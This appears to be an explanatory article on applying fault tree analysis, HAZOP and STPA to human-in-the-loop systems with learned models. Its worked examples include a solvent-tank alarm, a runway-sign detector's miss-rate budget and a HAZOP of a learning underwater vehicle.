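# Hazard analysis for human-in-the-loop systems that rely on learned attention

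## Hazard analysis and learned attention: the basic ideas

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Its two best-known methods date from the 1960s. H. A. Watson developed fault tree analysis (FTA) at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) grew out of a 1963 design review at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, in which three people spent three days a week for four months going through the plans of a new phenol plant. Both methods suit machinery whose parts, such as valves, relays and pumps, have known functions and mostly fail in known ways.

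Some newer systems divide safety-critical work between a person and a trained model. The model might use a camera in a car to estimate whether the driver is watching the road, or mark suspicious patches on a scan for a radiologist. Such a system has a human in the loop, a person who must notice, decide or act for the system to work safely. It also depends on what the model has learned about where attention should go, or where a person's attention already is. Whether FTA and HAZOP can find the dangers in these systems depends largely on the methods' assumptions, which are easiest to see in a small example.

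### Hazards, risks and safeguards

Suppose, for example, that an operator in a control room must close the inlet valve on a tank of flammable solvent before the tank overflows. Two sensors measure the level in the tank. Either one can set off an alarm, which sounds a horn and displays the tank's name on the operator's screen.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm when conditions are unfavourable. The overfull tank is a hazard, even though it may hurt no one if nobody is nearby and nothing ignites the vapour. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, separate hazard from loss because engineers control only some of what leads to a loss. For example, the designers of a nuclear plant have some control over a release, but not over the wind direction that day. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A safeguard is anything that prevents a hazard or keeps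 it from causing harm, such as the alarm or a wall around the tank that would catch a spill.

### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the basic events that could cause it. The analyst deliberately moves in small steps, from each event to its immediate causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's guide to the method, gives the example of a tap that produces no water. The immediate cause is a blocked tap or a lack of water reaching the tap. The root cause may be a burst main in the street, but an analyst who jumps straight to it will miss the causes in between.

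For the tank, let the top event be "the operator gets no effective warning". Beneath it sits an OR gate with two inputs: "the alarm does not sound" and "the operator would miss the alarm even if it sounded". Beneath "the alarm does not sound" sits an AND gate, because both sensors must fail to detect the high level. (A real tree would add the horn, the wiring and the power supply.) The gates have simple arithmetic:

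AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the probability of the other, then P(B given A) is P(B), and P(A and B) becomes P(A) × P(B) in both lines. Suppose each sensor misses a high level once in 100 times and the operator misses the alarm once in 1,000. The AND gate gives a probability of 0.0001 for the silent alarm. The OR gate gives about 0.0011 for the top event, and about 90% of that comes from the operator.

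Independence matters far more at an AND gate than at an OR gate. Adding the inputs of an OR gate can only overstate the danger, but multiplying the inputs of an AND gate can badly understate it. If foam on the solvent makes both sensors give wrong readings, and nothing else ever does, the second sensor adds no protection and the chance of a silent alarm is 1 in 100. Foam is then a common cause, one condition that defeats several safeguards at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three redundant components, each failing once in 1,000 times. Multiplication puts the chance that all three fail at one in a billion. If just 1 percent of the failures have a cause that all three share, the chance is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. An analyst can add a common cause to the tree as a separate basic event, but only if they have thought of it.

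The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) warns that a result as small as 10⁻¹⁶ means only that the system will fail "in a way not considered", and much more often than calculated.

Fault trees can include dangerous outputs from working components, although critics sometimes treat them as a method for broken parts alone. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a failure, where a component does not do its job, from the wider class of faults. If a drawbridge rises because its attendant pressed the button at the wrong moment, the bridge has not failed, since it is supposed to rise on command. The untimely rising is still a fault and belongs in the tree.

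Other conventions in the NASA handbook will matter more for people and learned models. Every event in a tree either happens or does not. The usual formula for a component's failure probability over a time t is P = 1 − e^(−λt), with a constant failure rate λ. Where two systems feed signals back to each other, the analyst cuts the loop to keep the tree from being circular. The handbook also generally advises leaving out errors of commission, in which a person takes a wrong action rather than omitting a right one, because there is no clear limit to the wrong actions a person might take.

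### Hazard and operability analysis

In a HAZOP, a team examines a design part by part to find how the system could depart from it. The team divides the system into nodes, sections small enough to discuss in one go, and writes down the design intent of each node, a statement of what that part should do. It then combines the intent with each guide word from a fixed list to produce deviations. The guide words are typically "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", often with "early" and "late". For every deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences and decides whether the existing safeguards are enough.

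In this example, the node is the alarm. Its design intent is to sound and identify the tank within two seconds of the level passing 90 percent.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The alarm stays silent | Foam misleads both sensors |
| Less | The horn is too quiet to hear | A previous shift turned it down |
| Late | The alarm comes after a minute | A filter smooths the signal too heavily |
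| As well as | Thirty other alarms sound with it | A power dip has upset the whole unit |
| Other than | The screen names a different tank | Someone swapped two cables during maintenance |

In *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies*, a guide hosted by the University of Auckland, a deviation is meaningful only if it has a credible cause, which may be hardware failure, human error or outside disruption. The team disregards trivial consequences. The international standard for the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers the procedure from preparation to follow-up and includes examples from a broad range of applications.

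HAZOP produces a list of problems and actions, without probabilities. Much of its value comes from putting a designer, an operator and a maintainer in the same room and making them discuss the row about thirty other alarms, even if none of them would have raised it. It also needs a settled design, because a team that spends weeks on a set of drawings assumes they will still describe the plant when the work is finished.

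### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The third method is newer and starts from accidents in which no part was broken. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors in the legs. Those sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This effect was known, but the software requirements did not include it. The software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, even though it met its requirements and the sensors behaved as expected.

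System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, adds the element that explains the most, the process model, which is the controller's current picture of the process. In the lander, the process model held the value "on the ground" while the craft was in the air. A human controller's process model is what the person believes is happening.

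Leveson and Thomas set out four steps, which the tank can illustrate.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is death or injury and the hazard is a tank filled beyond its limit.
2. Model the control structure. The operator commands the valve; level readings and alarms come back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. One is that the operator does not close the valve while the level is rising past the limit. Another is that the operator closes it too late.
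4. Identify loss scenarios, the reasons why an unsafe action might occur or a safe one might have no effect. For instance, thirty alarms sound together, the operator silences the whole group, and the tank's alarm goes with it.

Nothing has failed in that last scenario. The fourth step gives an analyst the least guidance. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly because newcomers can get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

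Learned controllers are still difficult to analyse with STPA, though. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They point out that ordinary STPA assumes an analyst can identify individual control actions and the contexts in which they occur. When the control logic is spread through a neural network, the decision behind any one action is hard to find. Examining every possible situation at once also soon requires too much computation. Their version splits the mission into phases and relies on experiments to find loss scenarios.

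### Three things called attention

When a trained model sits between the sensors and the operator, "learned attention" can mean three different things, and an analyst who confuses them will look for the wrong hazards.

In many neural networks, attention is a calculation that gives each piece of the input a weight and combines the pieces according to those weights. A model that uses all the plant's signals to predict which tanks are in trouble may use attention. The danger is that the model could give too little weight to the rising level in one tank and make a wrong prediction.

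Attention can also mean the operator's attention, which a model tries to estimate. For example, a camera follows the operator's eyes, and the model infers whether the operator has noticed the tank. Suppose the system doesn't sound the horn when the model estimates that the operator is already looking. A person can look straight at a number without taking it in, so the horn may stay quiet when the operator needs it. The model is then wrong about the operator, even if the tank readings are correct.

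In the remaining sense, the model directs a person's attention by selecting what to show them. When thirty alarms arrive together, it puts five at the top of the screen. If the tank's alarm is not among them, the operator may never learn of it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion or to miss what the automation did not flag, makes the omission worse because a short, tidy list looks complete.

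One product can contain all three. An alarm-ranking model may use attention weights internally, take the operator's gaze as an input, and rearrange the screen.

### How attention weights shift

The usual calculation inside a network is the softmax. The network computes a score sᵢ for each input item i and turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the score measures how well two vectors shaped by training match: the query, which represents the information sought, and the key, which is attached to the item.

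Suppose three signals have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first is the tank's level. The exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Then a fourth signal arrives with a score of 3, perhaps a noisy vibration reading of no importance. Its exponential is about 20.09, which raises the sum to 31.19. The new signal gets a weight of about 0.64, and the weight on the tank's level falls to about 0.24. Because the weights must sum to 1, the tank's level loses weight even though the level and its score have not changed and every component has computed what it should.

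Such a fall is not always bad. If the new signal is a fire alarm, it should take most of the weight. Whether the shift is dangerous depends on whether the network learned to score that kind of signal sensibly, which can't be determined from the formula.

An attention weight also does not by itself measure influence on the output. The network multiplies each weight by the item's value and adds up the results. If the first of the three original signals has a value of 0.1 and the second a value of 2, the first contributes about 0.07 and the second about 0.49, seven times as much with roughly a third of the weight. Real networks also stack many such layers, mix the items together and let information bypass the attention step. An engineer who reads a high weight for the tank therefore learns about only one intermediate calculation. Changing the tank's level and watching the ranking is a safer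 way to find out whether the level affects the ranking.

### Dangerous outputs from working components

The distractor is a small example of performance insufficiency, in which a component works as built but produces a dangerous output because what it learned does not cover the situation. In a component failure, such as a burned-out sensor, the component departs from its specification. A technician can find the fault and fix it by installing a replacement of the same type. Replacing the ranking model with an identical copy would not help, because the copy would rank the same alarm too low.

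The older fault categories do not fit this case well. Stamatelatos and colleagues sort faults into three groups. A primary fault occurs in conditions for which the component is qualified, as when a tank with a bad weld bursts below its rated pressure. A secondary fault occurs outside those conditions, and a command fault is correct operation at the wrong time or place, for instance because of a bad signal from upstream. A buried alarm is a command fault at the screen, which displayed what it received. Tracing the cause back into the model, however, reveals no equivalent of the bad weld and no bad signal. A secondary fault seems the closest category, but applying it requires knowing the limits of the conditions for which the model is qualified. A tank's rated pressure gives that limit as a single figure, whereas a trained model's limits depend on its training data and are not fully known.

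### Four assumptions

FTA and HAZOP lean on four assumptions, which hold well enough for pumps and valves. Learned attention strains all of them.

Hazard analysis usually treats failures as identifiable events, such as a relay failing to close. An attention weight can slide from 0.67 to 0.24 with no point at which it has failed. One way around this is to ignore the inside of the model and count wrong outputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a HAZOP to find chains of events that lead to danger, then turn those chains into a fault tree in which misclassifications can be basic events. They count only the errors that affect safety, such as labelling a red traffic light green, but not the reverse. This is workable when every input has a right answer, as it does for a detector that picks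 out runway signs from an aircraft. It is much less clear what counts as an error in a ranking of thirty alarms. The fault tree also doesn't cover what happens inside the model. Senczyszyn and colleagues observe that fault trees draw on the modular design of traditional control systems, where engineers can verify perception, planning and motor control one at a time. A policy learned end to end isn't divided into modules like these.

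*Probabilities are stable.* Dong and colleagues define the chance that a classifier gets its next input wrong as

pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies input x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the operational profile, a description of how likely each input is in actual use. So the figure belongs to the model and its surroundings jointly. Say the ranking model buries the tank's alarm 1 percent of the time on ordinary days and 20 percent of the time when alarms flood in. If 2 percent of high-level events fall within floods, the overall rate is 1.4 percent. If the plant ages and the share rises to 10 percent, the rate is 2.9 percent. It has doubled, and nobody has touched the model.

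Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the rate at which both fail only if they fail independently. Suppose the operator also glances at the tank's gauge as a routine check, and misses a high level 5 percent of the time on ordinary days but 50 percent of the time during a flood. If a tenth of high-level events occur during floods, the check fails 9.5 percent of the time on average. Multiplying 2.9 percent by 9.5 percent would give a joint failure rate of about 0.3 percent. Calculating the joint rate separately for ordinary days and floods, then adding the weighted results, gives just over 1 percent, nearly four times as much. The rate is higher because floods make both the person and the model more likely to fail, and floods are the main reason people add a model of this kind.

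*The design intent can be written down.* A HAZOP team looks for deviations from a stated intent, such as "the tank's alarm sounds within two seconds of the level passing 90 percent." The team can't do this with "show the operator what matters most" until someone specifies what matters most, and developers train a model largely because they can't specify it. They supply examples or a reward instead. A team can still write intents for particular outputs, such as keeping the tank's alarm among the top five whenever the level is above 90 percent, and analysts have adapted the guide words for a learning underwater vehicle. But each of these intents covers a situation that someone on the team foresaw, and the plant bought the model for situations that nobody foresaw.

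## A fault tree for a learned runway-sign detector

A runway-sign detector suits fault tree analysis because its intent is easy to write down and its answer for each image is either right or wrong. The main doubts are therefore whether the probabilities are stable and independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the number of images needed to test the network from a safety target for an aircraft function. It adapts, and in places corrects, an earlier analysis in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

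The system helps pilots while they taxi. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network classifies each image by whether it contains a "No Entry" sign, which marks an area the aircraft must not enter. A simple rule combines the results for twelve successive images. If the rule confirms a sign, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit, in case the pilot is distracted and has not noticed it. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

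The time available limits the number of images the detector can collect. Dmitriev and colleagues assumed a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (about 15 metres per second), a pilot who takes three seconds to react, braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, and a detector that works from 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. By this rough calculation, this leaves 19 metres, or a little over a second, to collect all twelve images.

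### From the safety target to the detector's budget

In civil aviation, the allowed frequency of a hazard depends on its severity. Dmitriev and colleagues rated a malfunction of the alert as minor, meaning a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew. The target for a minor hazard is at most 10⁻³ per flight hour, or once in 1,000 hours. They rated it minor because the pilot is still responsible for looking out for signs and the alert only adds protection. However, whatever hides a sign from the camera may also hide it from the pilot. Pai's tree stops at the alert, so unlike the tree for the solvent tank, it has no branch for a person who misses a working alert.

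The top event is a malfunction of the alert, meaning that the system either alerts when there is no sign or fails to alert when there is one. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the whole alert function. Pai separates the two because an alert can be missing while all the equipment is running. The top event can occur because the cockpit's warning system malfunctions, hardware fails at random, or the controller malfunctions. The detector can cause the controller to malfunction by confirming a sign that isn't there or failing to confirm one that is.

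Dmitriev and colleagues gave missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of the 4 × 10⁻³ that the full target would allow for a four-hour flight. Because a flight encounters two "No Entry" signs on average, they halved the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai keeps this figure but applies it to each taxi operation. The detector is therefore allowed to fail to confirm a sign about once in 5,000 operations.

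### Why a working network appears as a basic event

Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software. For software, they use a development process intended to find and remove mistakes before the aircraft flies, with stricter requirements where the possible harm is greater. Pai follows this practice for the ordinary code in the controller and the cockpit warning system, so the tree does not include mistakes in that code.

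The detector is different because its developers could follow every step of a strict process and still produce a network that misses some signs. Reviewing the code will not remove this performance insufficiency. Leaving the detector's malfunction out of the tree would mean assuming that the network is perfect. Pai therefore includes it as a basic event, and acknowledges that this departs from the recommended practice.

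Pai argues, in line with Dong and colleagues' integral, that the chance lies in which image comes next. This answers a possible objection that nothing about the network is random, since after training it is fixed and always produces the same answer for the same image.

A fault tree needs a probability for each basic event, and the arithmetic is the same whether that probability comes from relay wear or from the mix of signs at an airport. But if a missed sign is treated as a basic event, the tree has no branches beneath it. Engineers can then use the tree to estimate how often the detector may miss a sign, but not to find out which signs it misses or why.

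Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe such events in more detail in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They assessed a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown, where a failure could be catastrophic. Their list of failure conditions includes two for the network itself, neither of which involves a broken part. In one, noise or distortion that was absent from the training data leads to a wrong output. In the other, the input has drifted away from the training data, perhaps because someone changed a sensor, and a filter rejects it, so the network produces no output.

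### Six hits in twelve images

The budget covers a whole encounter with a sign, but developers train and test the network on single images. To connect the two, Pai treats the twelve results as twelve tosses of a biased coin, each with the same miss probability p and none affecting the others. The rule confirms a sign if at least six of the twelve images are hits. Seven misses therefore defeat it, and the probability of seven or more is

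P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. This probability reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. The formula then gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget.

In Pai's graph, the tolerable miss rate rises from roughly 0.09 to 0.18 as the rule loosens from seven required hits to five. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five hits and a miss rate of up to 0.19, using the Poisson distribution. In the binomial formula, their values give about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget. A looser rule also makes it easier for a few false detections to set off an alert, and pilots may stop heeding a system that often gives false warnings. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and concedes that the current requirements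 are too optimistic without them. The derivation also assumes a working, calibrated camera and a scene with nothing that resembles a "No Entry" sign.

The last step is the size of the test. A team can only estimate the true miss rate from a sample, and the estimate must be close enough to rule out a true rate above 0.124. The gap between 0.124 and the required 0.1 is 0.024. Pai takes half of it, 0.012, as the tolerance ε, and accepts a probability δ of 1 in 1,000 that the estimate is further off than that. A general result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of samples:

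n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

The inequality holds for any mix of images, provided the samples are independent and come from actual operating conditions. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of samples needed.

A miss rate of one image in ten is not a demanding standard for a modern detector, but it satisfies the budget of one encounter in 5,000, almost entirely because of the vote. If misses are independent across images, combining twelve images reduces a 1 in 10 chance of a miss to a 1 in 20,000 chance of a missing alert, a factor of about 2,000. If the twelve results always agreed, the vote would add nothing and the detector would exceed its budget by a factor of 500.

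### Twelve images of the same sign

The twelve images show one sign, in the same light and weather, within little more than a second. If the sign is faded or half covered in snow in one image, it is in all of them. Pai accepts that the results are not independent, but the analysis includes no estimate of how much this matters.

The following calculation is not Pai's, and its proportions of difficult signs are invented. Let the network miss ordinary signs in one image out of ten, independently, and let there be a small share of signs that it misses in every image. For a share of 1 in 1,000, the probability of seven or more misses is

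0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.00105

| Signs missed in every image | Average miss rate per image | Probability of a missing alert | Share of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | One quarter |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1001 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Three quarters |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1009 | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | Five times |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1090 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | Fifty times |

If one sign in 1,000 is always missed, the detector exceeds its budget about five times over, but its average miss rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.1009. The test allows an error of 0.012, so it cannot detect such a small change. Lowering the miss rate on ordinary signs from 0.1 to 0.0991 would bring the average back to exactly 0.1 and leave the danger almost unchanged. To stay within budget, the detector can have no more than roughly one always-missed sign in 6,700.

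More images of the same kind wouldn't help. A team might get 26,393 independent samples by taking one image from each of 26,393 encounters. About 26 of those images would show signs that the detector always misses, and each would count as one ordinary miss among some 2,600 others. The team couldn't tell that the detector would also have missed the sign in the next eleven images from the same encounter.

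This section has no published figures for how often runway signs behave like this, but road signs offer a comparison. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a convolutional network on series of ten images, each taken as a car approached a German traffic sign. The network misclassified 7.89 percent of the images. A majority vote over all ten roughly halved the error rate, to 3.69 percent. If the errors had been independent, the binomial formula gives a reduction of more than a hundredfold, to less than 0.1 percent.

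Groß and colleagues added the rain, haze and dirt to the images by computer and mostly kept them constant within a series, so the experiment had some persistence built in. That seems reasonably realistic, since a dirty lens stays dirty from one frame to the next. When they multiplied the network's uncertainty estimates for successive images, as if the errors were independent, the result was overconfident at almost every level. An estimate that took account of the history of the series did much better.

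Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, met the same difficulty in a safety argument for a laser-based car detector. In their example, a self-driving car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software drops the vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row, and five more frames without braking can make a crash unavoidable. They therefore used the binomial formula, as Pai did, to calculate the chance of at least 14 misses in up to 55 frames. They noted that the formula suits only typical cars, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it.

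Extra cameras would not necessarily help either. Paul and colleagues' runway system has three channels, each with its own camera and network. In their results, a network trained on simulated images from all times of day had an average squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. If all three channels used such a network, they would all become less accurate at night.

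### How far Pai's reply goes

Pai argues that the binomial model serves only to set requirements, and that the team must verify the detector separately on realistic, correlated data, without assuming independence. This defence is reasonable up to a point. The requirements include the budget itself, a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ that the system fails to confirm a sign in a taxi operation. A team that tested this directly, on enough complete approaches, would discover the signs that the detector always misses.

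Pai goes further and argues that the requirements satisfy the safety target "by construction". Random misses lie between perfect performance and a detector that always fails, the argument goes, so any detector that meets the requirements will be at least as safe as the random model. The always-missed signs are a counterexample for the single-image requirements. A detector can have an average miss rate of exactly 0.1, feed its results into the six-hit rule, and still exceed the budget fivefold. The miss rate of 0.1 is a reasonable design goal, but meeting it is not evidence that the system is safe enough.

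To show with 95 percent confidence that alerts are missing on fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches to "No Entry" signs, a team would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missing alert. (The probability of n approaches without one is (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 15,000.) The twelve images of an approach count as one trial. The approaches have to include different signs, airports and weather in the proportions that aircraft meet in service, so filming the same clean sign 15,000 times would not be enough. This much testing is still feasible for a hazard rated as minor, but testing alone is unlikely to be enough for Paul and colleagues' runway system, where the severity is catastrophic.

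### Networks that attend over past images

Pai's detector is a stateless convolutional network, so each answer depends only on the current image and has no effect on the next answer. Its misses still cluster, because successive images are alike. "Learned attention" describes the detector only in the broad sense that training has determined which parts of an image affect its answer.

A network that attends over past images would need a different analysis. Suppose it assigns attention weights to the last twelve images and gives a new answer each time another arrives. The same image can lead to a hit or a miss depending on what came before it, so a team can't measure the miss rate by testing single images in shuffled order. Successive answers also share eleven of their twelve inputs. If a burst of glare receives a large weight, it may spoil every answer until the glare drops out of the twelve-image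 window. A rule that counts hits among these answers would count much of the same evidence repeatedly.

Memory can also make the detector safer, because after one clear view of the sign it may keep recognizing the sign in several blurred ones. Whether memory helps or harms, the team should treat the whole approach as a single input with one right answer, a confirmed sign in time for the pilot to stop. The basic event is then "no confirmation in time". Pai's method can still assign this event a probability if it uses sequences instead of images, but the team can no longer work out the probability for the whole approach from those for single images.

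Tracking software in cars already has a simple form of memory, and its designers have had to decide how to interpret a run of missed detections. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) added a hidden yes-or-no property to each tracked object that records whether the detector can currently detect it. In one example, a dark, distant car goes undetected for three steps and then reappears. If the tracker assumes that misses are independent and occur 5 percent of the time, its confidence that the car exists falls from 99.9 percent to 11 percent, because three misses in a row would be very unlikely if the car were there. With the hidden property, its confidence falls only to 87.5 percent. The change improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

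### Splitting the miss rate by condition

Salay and colleagues divide the scenes by conditions that affect the detector, rather than using one miss rate for all of them. They calculate the danger within each condition and add the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs. They suggest finding the conditions with a version of HAZOP for computer vision. The calculation method can also vary by condition, because misses caused by rain may be close to independent from frame to frame, whereas misses caused by a car's reflective paint will continue for as long as the car is in view.

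Their worked example, which separates crowded scenes from ordinary ones, also shows a drawback of splitting the data. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of 67 crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7 and 11.0 percent, which the binomial formula converted into probabilities of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.1 × 10⁻³. Crowded scenes made up 3.5 percent of the data but accounted for almost nine tenths of the calculated danger. Since the measured miss rate was lower in crowded scenes, most of that danger reflects the shortage of crowded frames. Each further split leaves fewer images in each group, and requiring many successive misses magnifies the resulting uncertainty.

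### Causal Bayesian networks

A causal Bayesian network can represent several overlapping conditions. It is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table with the probabilities of its states for every combination of its causes' states. For the runway detector, a node for the sign's condition would have arrows to all twelve images. Once the condition is known, the misses might reasonably be independent. The calculation for always-missed signs corresponds to the smallest version of such a network.

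An ordinary fault tree could also handle that version if an analyst added a basic event, "the sign is of a kind that the detector always misses", beneath an OR gate. The network has an advantage when a condition has more than two states or affects several parts of the system through different routes.

In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) compared a fault tree with a Bayesian network for a car with two different sensors, using invented but realistic data. In the fault tree, heavy traffic, small objects and blocked views are independent basic events. In the Bayesian network, heavy traffic is a common cause that affects both sensors. It affects the first by making blocked views more likely, and it degrades the second directly. Going from light to heavy traffic makes the combined system 9.6 times as likely to miss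 an object, and about 82 percent of that increase comes through the second sensor alone. A designer would therefore gain more from improving that sensor in traffic than from dealing with blocked views.

In this example, accounting for the shared cause raises the overall probability by only 6 percent. Based on Gansch and colleagues' tables, multiplying the two sensors' average miss rates gives a probability of 1.83 × 10⁻⁴ that both miss the same object, compared with 1.93 × 10⁻⁴ when the shared cause is included. The runway detector is a much worse case because its twelve "sensors" are all the same camera and network, pointed at the same sign.

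A smaller example better shows why the arrows are useful. Gansch and colleagues imagine a camera that performs better in bright images than in dark ones. In their data, this is mainly because bright images come from sunny days, and sun helps the camera in other ways. Someone who knew only the correlation would brighten every image before the network processes it, but that slightly raises the miss rate, from 5.5 to 5.66 percent. Shifting the images towards medium brightness, the remedy that follows from the causal analysis, slightly lowers it, to 5.39 percent.

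Gansch and colleagues prefer arrows drawn by experts and tables filled in from data. Like a fault tree, the method therefore depends on someone having thought of the condition. They have not yet tried it on data from a real system.

### Fault trees with deficiencies

Component fault and deficiency trees stay closer to existing practice. *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (Zeller, 2022) introduced them to analyse failures and performance insufficiencies together, which the car industry covers in separate standards. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), ISO 26262 deals with departures from specified behaviour and does not yet cover the insufficiencies of AI components well. A companion standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" covers these insufficiencies and uses the term "triggering condition" for the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

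In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree, with inputs and outputs that connect it to its neighbours, and engineers can reuse the tree wherever they reuse the component. Zeller's extension lists each component's deficiencies alongside its ordinary faults, and adds measures to counter them. For the runway detector, a broken lens might be a fault and "misses faded signs" a deficiency, with a check against the airport map as the measure. *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021), an earlier Siemens demonstration, used component fault trees to analyse both faults and deficiencies in a self-driving toy vehicle.

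The extended tree records what the detector is bad at, which is part of what Pai's single basic event leaves out. Its entries can still be dependent. If fading and low sun both make signs hard to detect and are both common at the same airport, an analyst still has to model the connection or calculate the two cases separately.

Naming the condition also makes testing easier. A team that suspects faded signs can film a few hundred of them, measure how often the system fails to confirm them, and check airports' maintenance records to see how common they are. This takes far less work than waiting for faded signs to turn up by chance among 15,000 approaches. This approach doesn't help with a kind of sign that the detector always misses and that nobody has thought to put in the tree.

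## HAZOP applied to a learning underwater vehicle

HAZOP can help a team think of conditions such as faded signs, but the team needs a design to examine, and a trained network barely has one that people can read. Unlike a drawing of a pump, a diagram of a network doesn't show what each part is for. It shows layers of arithmetic, with numbers that came from training rather than from an engineer's decisions.

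*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to components of this kind. It introduces a method called HILLS and tries it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that must find and enter a dock. After a user starts the mission, a camera sends images to YOLO, a neural network that detects and locates objects, and planning software uses the result to choose a path. Like the runway-sign detector, YOLO has learned attention only in the broad sense of the term.

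### Three levels of nodes

An ordinary HAZOP of the vehicle can identify the deviation "the network misclassifies an object". The team can then add protection around the network, such as acoustic guidance that works without the camera. But the team can't trace the mistake further back, because the vehicle's design doesn't show how people collected the images or trained the network. HILLS therefore adds two levels below the system level.

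At the system level, the nodes are the vehicle's functional blocks, including the hardware and the transmission of data from the camera to the network. At the lifecycle level, most nodes are jobs developers do before the vehicle enters the water: collecting images, labelling them, cleaning the data, choosing the training settings and deploying the model. The inner level covers the network. In a network with up to five layers, each layer is a node. YOLO is much larger, so the analysis groups its layers into one block that extracts image features and another that detects objects.

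The division isn't entirely consistent. Localisation, which works out positions, appears at the lifecycle level, although it runs during the mission and can fail because of a broken sensor. The user also has a node, but the human errors that Qi and colleagues discuss are mainly those of developers. They say little about a supervisor who might fail to notice a problem with the vehicle.

A HILLS team starts at the system level and works down. Qi and colleagues assume that remedies are easier to apply at higher levels, so the team may stop before reaching the inside of the network if it has already found and dealt with every hazard.

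### Guide words for data and training

Many of the traditional guide words still work at the system level. For example, "no" can describe a camera that sends no data. Qi and colleagues redefine some of the guide words for the lifecycle level, where "less" and "more" refer to the amount of data instead of the volume of a substance, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting.

They also introduce five guide words for the two lower levels. "Wrong" means a setting or value is incorrect, and "incomplete" means a value has something missing. "Invalid" means the data may conflict with another component. "Perturbed" means an outside attacker has altered the data, and "incapable" means people cannot label some of it. The rows below come from the analysis, with simplified wording.

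| Level | Node and deviation | Hazard or latent hazard | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data transmission: no action | The vehicle follows an erratic path | The camera briefly sends no data | Use acoustic guidance; keep a greater distance when uncertain |
| Lifecycle | Labelling: wrong label | The network's accuracy is low | Somebody labels an image incorrectly | Check the labels; set a minimum reliability for critical objects |
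| Lifecycle | Data collection: attacked | An attacker poisons the training data | The input data is contaminated | Check where the data came from |
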